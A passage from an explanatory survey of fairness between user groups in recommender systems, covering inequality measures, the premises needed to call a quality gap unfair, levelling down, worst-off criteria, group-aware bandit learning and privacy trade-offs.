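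Formulas that divide by the average score are undefined when every score is 0. The thesis defines the Atkinson index as 0 in that case, so a recommender that gives no useful suggestions to any user is rated perfectly fair.

Some weaknesses of a measure appear only when testers use it on data. For example, some measures produce values in such a narrow range that very different systems look alike. The Atkinson index between music groups is 0.002 for GLM-4 and 0.017 for Qwen2.5. Both values look close to perfect, but the worst-served quarter of groups scored six times higher with GLM-4. The thesis therefore treats some measures as better suited to comparing systems than to judging a single one.

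None of the nine existing group measures both ranged from 0 to 1 and accounted for variation within groups, so Rampisela and colleagues added the Atkinson index. All ten measures treat attributes as unordered categories, so they give the same result for a steady decline in quality with age as for a random pattern with the same scores. The thesis suggests future research on measures that use the order of ages or years of experience.

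### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How far apart are the best- and worst-served groups? | Maximum gap |
| What fraction of the best-served group's quality does the worst-served group get? | Min-max ratio |
| How much do groups typically differ? | Standard deviation, mean absolute deviation, mean difference between pairs |
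| How large are the differences compared with average quality? | Coefficient of variation, Gini index, Atkinson index |
| How good are the lists that badly served groups get? | Average of the worst quarter |
| Does any group differ from the average, taking into account how many people are in it? | Size-weighted deviation |
| Are the differences larger than chance would produce? | F-statistic |
| How unequal are users, whatever group they belong to? | Gini or Atkinson index over individuals |

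For the music data, three figures would have been enough to avoid choosing Qwen2.5 by mistake: the maximum gap, the average score over all users and the average of the worst quarter.

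## Whether a gap in recommendation quality is unfair

Guo and colleagues treat the maximum gap as a system's degree of unfairness. Even a tester who has ruled out chance needs four premises to defend that reading:

1. The offline score measures how much users benefit from their lists.
2. A recommender owes every group the same quality.
3. The best-served and worst-served groups represent how the system treats its users.
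4. A smaller gap is better.

The first three link a large gap to the conclusion that the system is unfair. Developers rely on the fourth when they try to shrink the gap.

### Premise 1: the score measures benefit

An offline test credits a list for containing the item the user went on to choose. But people mostly choose from what a site shows them, which an earlier recommender decided. According to *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025), logged engagement therefore leans towards items the site displays often, which makes people's real preferences harder to infer. Testing more users does not solve this. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out that counting every item without feedback as unwanted produces systematic bias as well as noise.

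The bias can create a gap between groups. Suppose a new model ranks the held-out film first for half of the choices users made from the old home page, but for only a tenth of those they made by searching. Young women make 80% of their choices from the home page and older women make 20%. If the score is the share of held-out films ranked first, young women score $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$ and older women score $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. The gap is 0.24 even if both groups would enjoy the new lists equally.

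*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* compares ordinary offline scores with fuller records of what people like. For the film comparison, 51 active MovieLens users rated their interest in films recommended by several algorithms. The model ranking from the best offline set-up correlated only weakly with the ranking from these judgments, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for lists of ten. The model that did best on the judgments came 40th offline.

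For short videos, the team used KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. Every offline set-up gave a negative tau, between −0.17 and −0.59, so models that looked better offline tended to be worse. The team suggests this may be partly because it used watch times as ratings and the data lacked time order. The study compares models, not groups of users, so it does not show how inaccurate a measured gap between groups might be.

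A defender of the premise can reply that a gap in offline scores still shows that the network predicts one group's choices better than another's. Prediction accuracy reflects benefit more closely when people search for what they want than when they take whatever comes first. A platform can collect better evidence by showing each group a few randomly chosen items and recording the reactions.

Even then, one score may not suit every group. Ekstrand and Pera (2022) warn in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* that what counts as a good recommendation may differ between groups. For example, a child needs books at the right reading level, which a click does not measure.

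### Premise 2: groups are owed equal quality

Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues argue in *A Flexible Framework for Evaluating User and Item Fairness in Recommender Systems* that fairness can mean distributing benefits by merit and need instead of equally. They also describe how groups come to supply different amounts of data. If men, or people in regions with fast internet, click more, the model learns less about everyone else and gives them worse recommendations.

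Groups may also differ in how predictable they are. Imagine a perfect recommender that knows how likely each person is to choose each film next. An older man chooses one particular film with probability 0.6, a second with 0.2 and a third with 0.1. A young woman is equally likely to choose any of ten films. The best possible MRR for lists of five is then

$$0.6 + \frac{0.2}{2} + \frac{0.1}{3} \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15\right) \approx 0.23$$

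The gap is 0.50, and no recommender could close it without giving older men worse lists. The young woman has little reason to complain, since she would enjoy all five films on her list.

The usual reply is that such differences may come from earlier poor service, in a feedback loop where badly served people click less. Foulds and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They assume that systematic differences between protected groups come from structural oppression, and want a fairness definition to correct those differences instead of building them into the system. They also assume that people's potential does not differ much between groups. That is a reasonable starting point for loans or jobs, but it has no bearing on whether two groups' tastes in films are equally easy to predict.

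A tester can investigate what causes a gap in recommendation quality. If older women with 100 ratings get lists as good as those of young men with 100 ratings, the gap probably arises because older women have rated fewer films. But they may have rated fewer films because the site has served them badly, and this comparison would hide that. The tester could check by looking at new members. If the groups rate equally often in their first week and diverge later, poor service is a plausible cause.

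Some causes are also easier to fix than others. Ekstrand and Pera give the example of a music recommender that works poorly for listeners in one region because it has low-quality information about their songs. The company could improve that information. It seems easier to defend the claim that a company owes users the improvements it can reasonably make than that it owes every group the same score.

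How unfair a gap in recommendation quality is depends partly on the stakes. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) illustrates unfairness to users with a system that gives women worse job recommendations than other people. The same gap would matter less in film recommendations, because missing a suitable film does less harm than missing a suitable job.

### Premise 3: two groups represent the system

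With 294 groups on MovieLens, two average-sized groups contain 41 of the 6,040 users, or 0.7%. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) also points out, for classifiers, that most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group when several attributes define the groups. Performance for those two groups can change a great deal without much effect on the overall figure.

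The gap can also come almost entirely from groups that score far above the rest. If 292 groups score 0.30, one scores 0.60 and one scores 0.28, the maximum gap is 0.32, although no group does much worse than most others.

However, a system that gives one group much worse lists without a good reason is unfair to that group, even if the other 293 get identical quality. Ghosh and colleagues compare worst cases for this reason. But this argument justifies attention only to the worst-served group. In the example above, no group is worse off because one group scores 0.60. A tester can tell these two situations apart by also reporting how far the worst-served group falls below the average, which is about 0.02 here.

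### Premise 4: a smaller gap is better

The film service from earlier has four equally large groups. Its developers could change it in three ways:

| Version | Young women, older men | Older women, young men | Maximum gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A: worse lists for the best-served | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B: better lists for the worst-served | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
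| C: better lists for everyone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Choosing the version with the smallest gap would mean choosing Version A, which helps nobody and harms half the users, over Version C, which has the largest gap but gives every group better lists than it gets now.

Levelling down means reducing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field of fair machine learning does this by default, because most of its measures record only differences between groups. They object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group, so their objection doesn't apply to moving effort from one group to another when the second group improves as a result.

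Maheshwari and colleagues found levelling down in practice. They trained networks on CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs, to recognise whether a person is smiling. They defined the groups by four yes-or-no attributes (sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin). The table shows the lowest and highest false positive rates among the groups.

| Training method | Best-served group | Worst-served group | Difference |
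|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| FairGrad | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| INLP | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

All three fairness methods reduced the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups by the same amount. FairGrad, which reweights the groups during training, made both groups worse off. Adversarial training, which discourages the network from encoding the sensitive attributes, improved both. INLP slightly helped the worst-served group and slightly harmed the best-served. Maheshwari and colleagues also count INLP's result as levelling down, which seems too strict. Apart from FairGrad's harm to the best-served group, most of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

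The same team proposes a measure, α-intersectional fairness, that is meant to expose levelling down. If $w$ is the lowest group score and $b$ the highest, it should be

$$\alpha\,(1 - w) + (1 - \alpha)\left(1 - \frac{1 - b}{1 - w}\right)$$

The first part depends only on the worst-served group and the second on the difference between the groups. Lower values are better. The published formula omits the "1 −" at the start of the second part, so perfectly equal groups get the worst possible value for that part. The team's worked example fits the corrected formula, but its CelebA results fit the published one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, FairGrad scores as less fair than the unmodified network in the published results (0.40 against 0.31). With the corrected formula, it would score as fairer (about 0.52 against 0.57), which would hide the levelling down. Reading the two group scores directly is safer.

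Levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-served group's lists worse, is especially hard to justify in recommendation. Ekstrand and Pera note that in most domains, giving one user a good list takes nothing from another. They see the poor lists that some users get as the real problem, and the gap as a symptom. According to *Fairness in Recommendation*, some research has improved both accuracy and fairness between user groups by defining the groups and measures carefully.

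### Judging by the worst-served group

An alternative is to choose the system whose worst-served group has the highest score. This standard comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) applies the principle to search and recommendation, and gives Rawls's reasoning that people who did not know which position they would end up in would choose the arrangement with the best worst outcome. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) explains that the absolute position of the worst-off matters, not how far they are behind others.

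By this standard, version A is no better than the current system, while B and C are better. Using it also avoids the mistake of choosing Qwen2.5 because of its small gap in the music test.

B and C tie under this standard because their worst-served groups both score 0.30. *Pessimistic Evaluation* reports that such ties are common. Among the systems entered in a 2021 search competition, 83% tied when judged only by their worst NDCG. Leximin, a rule from the economist Amartya Sen, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst scores, then the third-worst, and so on. Under leximin, C would rank above B.

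Some people would still prefer B. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) raises the objection that the most privileged group may remain far ahead of the least privileged. It is hard to see how better film recommendations for young women harm young men. The objection is stronger for job adverts, because people who see a vacancy first may take the job from others.

Rawls was describing a just society, and *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* notes that companies may not feel bound by his principle. The lowest-scoring group may also simply have tastes that are hard to predict. One way to adjust for this is to divide each group's score by the best score possible for it, much as *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) uses each person's normalised utility. If the older men above score 0.55 out of a possible 0.73 and the young women 0.20 out of 0.23,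 the men get about 75% of what is possible and the women about 88%, so the lower-scoring group is better served. Outside a simulation, however, nobody knows the best possible score.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum thresholds instead. With a minimum score of 0.25 for every group, B and C pass, while A and the current system fail. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a similar idea for groups of items as a "minimum wage" in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*. They show that training on small batches moves a model away from this goal, and that the problem grows with the number of groups. This problem would probably affect user groups too, since a batch of 128 people cannot include someone from each of 294 groups.

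### What a recommender loses by ignoring groups

Raising the worst-served group's score may require the recommender to know who belongs to it. Ling and Ziani (November 2026) prove that a platform that knows nothing about the current visitor loses a fixed amount of welfare on every visit if some group would do better with a list other than the one that is best on average. The platform can learn from past visitors' ratings which single list is best overall, but not who the current visitor is.

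The earlier example, with a two-thirds majority and a one-third minority, gives the size of the loss for lists of any length. If the groups disagree about $r$ of the $K$ places, the platform fills those places with items that please only the majority. If a liked item is worth $V$, the average loss per visit is

$$KV - \left[(K - r)V + \tfrac{2}{3}\,rV\right] = \tfrac{1}{3}\,rV$$

The loss is a third of an item's maximum value for each place on which the groups disagree. With five films and three disagreements, as before, the loss averages one film per visit, and only the minority bears it.

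Because the proof leaves out the visitor's history, it supports using some information about the person, but not necessarily gender or age.

### Learning by intersection or by group

All the learning methods that Ling and Ziani compare use upper confidence bounds. For each item $j$, the platform keeps an average rating $\hat v_j$ and a count $N_j$ of how often it has shown the item, and recommends the items with the highest values of

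$$\hat v_j + V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_j}}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating and $t$ counts visits. The second term is large for rarely shown items, so the platform keeps showing them until it has enough evidence.

The platform can compute these values separately for every intersection or pool ratings by group. Separate learning has only a weak guarantee for rare intersections. With 15 items, lists of five and 200,000 visits, the bound on the average loss per visit for an intersection containing 1% of visitors is about four items' worth out of five.

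Pooling ratings within a group can permanently give some of its members bad recommendations. In one example, 80% of visitors belong only to group A and value item $x$ at 1. Another 10% belong only to group B and value item $y$ at 0.6. The remaining 10% belong to both groups and value $y$ at 0.5 and $x$ at 0. Most of A's ratings come from people who love $x$, so the pooled method keeps showing $x$ to people who belong to both groups.

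The next table gives the average total loss, in rating points, for an intersection with lists of five. The book figures are for 200,000 visits and the board-game figures for ten million.

| Method | Books, 15 items | Books, 72 items | Board games, 15 items | Board games, 72 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore groups | 2,250 | 3,940 | 212,800 | 1,340,600 |
| Separate learning for each intersection | 615 | 2,740 | 33,900 | 318,400 |
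| Pooled, one group's whole list | 1,097 | 621 | 80,000 | 638,000 |
| Pooled, items from several groups | 13 | 133 | 74,200 | 625,000 |

For books, the best pooled method easily did best. Ling and Ziani took real club memberships from Goodreads but simulated each person's book ratings by averaging the tastes assigned to their clubs. Pooling by club fits the assumption that tastes combine this way, so the result shows how well pooling works when the assumption is true, but not how often it is true. The board-game simulation used the average ratings that real people in each intersection had given on BoardGameGeek, and there separate learning did best. When the system recommended one game out of 72, pooling did slightly worse than ignoring groups altogether.

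Personalisation may matter less on a real site than in the board-game test, because Ling and Ziani removed games that nearly everyone liked. The groups in both tests came from club memberships or the themes of games people had rated, not from gender or age. The experiments support learning from people's interests, but they do not show that a recommender needs sensitive attributes.

### Privacy and discrimination

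Deldjoo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that a person's outcome changes when only their sensitive attribute changes. Disparate impact means that outcomes favour some groups over others, whatever information the system uses. For example, a university that ignores applicants' backgrounds avoids disparate treatment, but may cause disparate impact if some applicants had worse schooling. Adjusting its requirements for those applicants would reduce the disparate impact but risk disparate treatment. A recommender that uses gender to close a gap in recommendation quality faces the same conflict.

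The risk that equal scores conceal unfair treatment is greatest where past choices reflect discrimination. Suppose women on a job site clicked on fewer well-paid adverts because the site showed them fewer. A model trained on those clicks that uses gender could predict next clicks accurately, with an equal MRR for women and men, while still showing women fewer well-paid jobs.

One alternative is to require that recommendations do not depend on gender. Ekstrand and Pera list this among the goals that researchers pursue. It can make recommendations worse when men and women have different tastes. On the site where 90% of men prefer horror and 90% of women prefer romance, showing both genders the same share of horror films would satisfy at most 60% of users, averaged over the two genders, even if the site knew everyone's taste.

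Privacy limits what a platform can do. Ghosh and colleagues note that European data protection law regulates profiling and data collection. LinkedIn also found that many people decline to give their details. Gohar and Cheng describe methods that approximate the groups from data correlated with protected attributes, without collecting the attributes themselves. People then have to disclose less, but inferring someone's ethnicity from other data may intrude on their privacy just as much.

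A platform can also let its testers use sensitive attributes while keeping them out of the recommender. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) does this in its experiments by using gender only in the test set, and FairRec can work the same way. This seems a sensible default for films and music, since past choices usually predict someone's taste better than age does, and adding attributes to the prompts in the music test mostly made little difference to quality.

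New users are the hard case because they have no history. Ling and Ziani suggest studying systems that start from group tastes and switch to more specific estimates as they collect more data. A film site could do this by asking new members which genres they like, rather than their gender or age.
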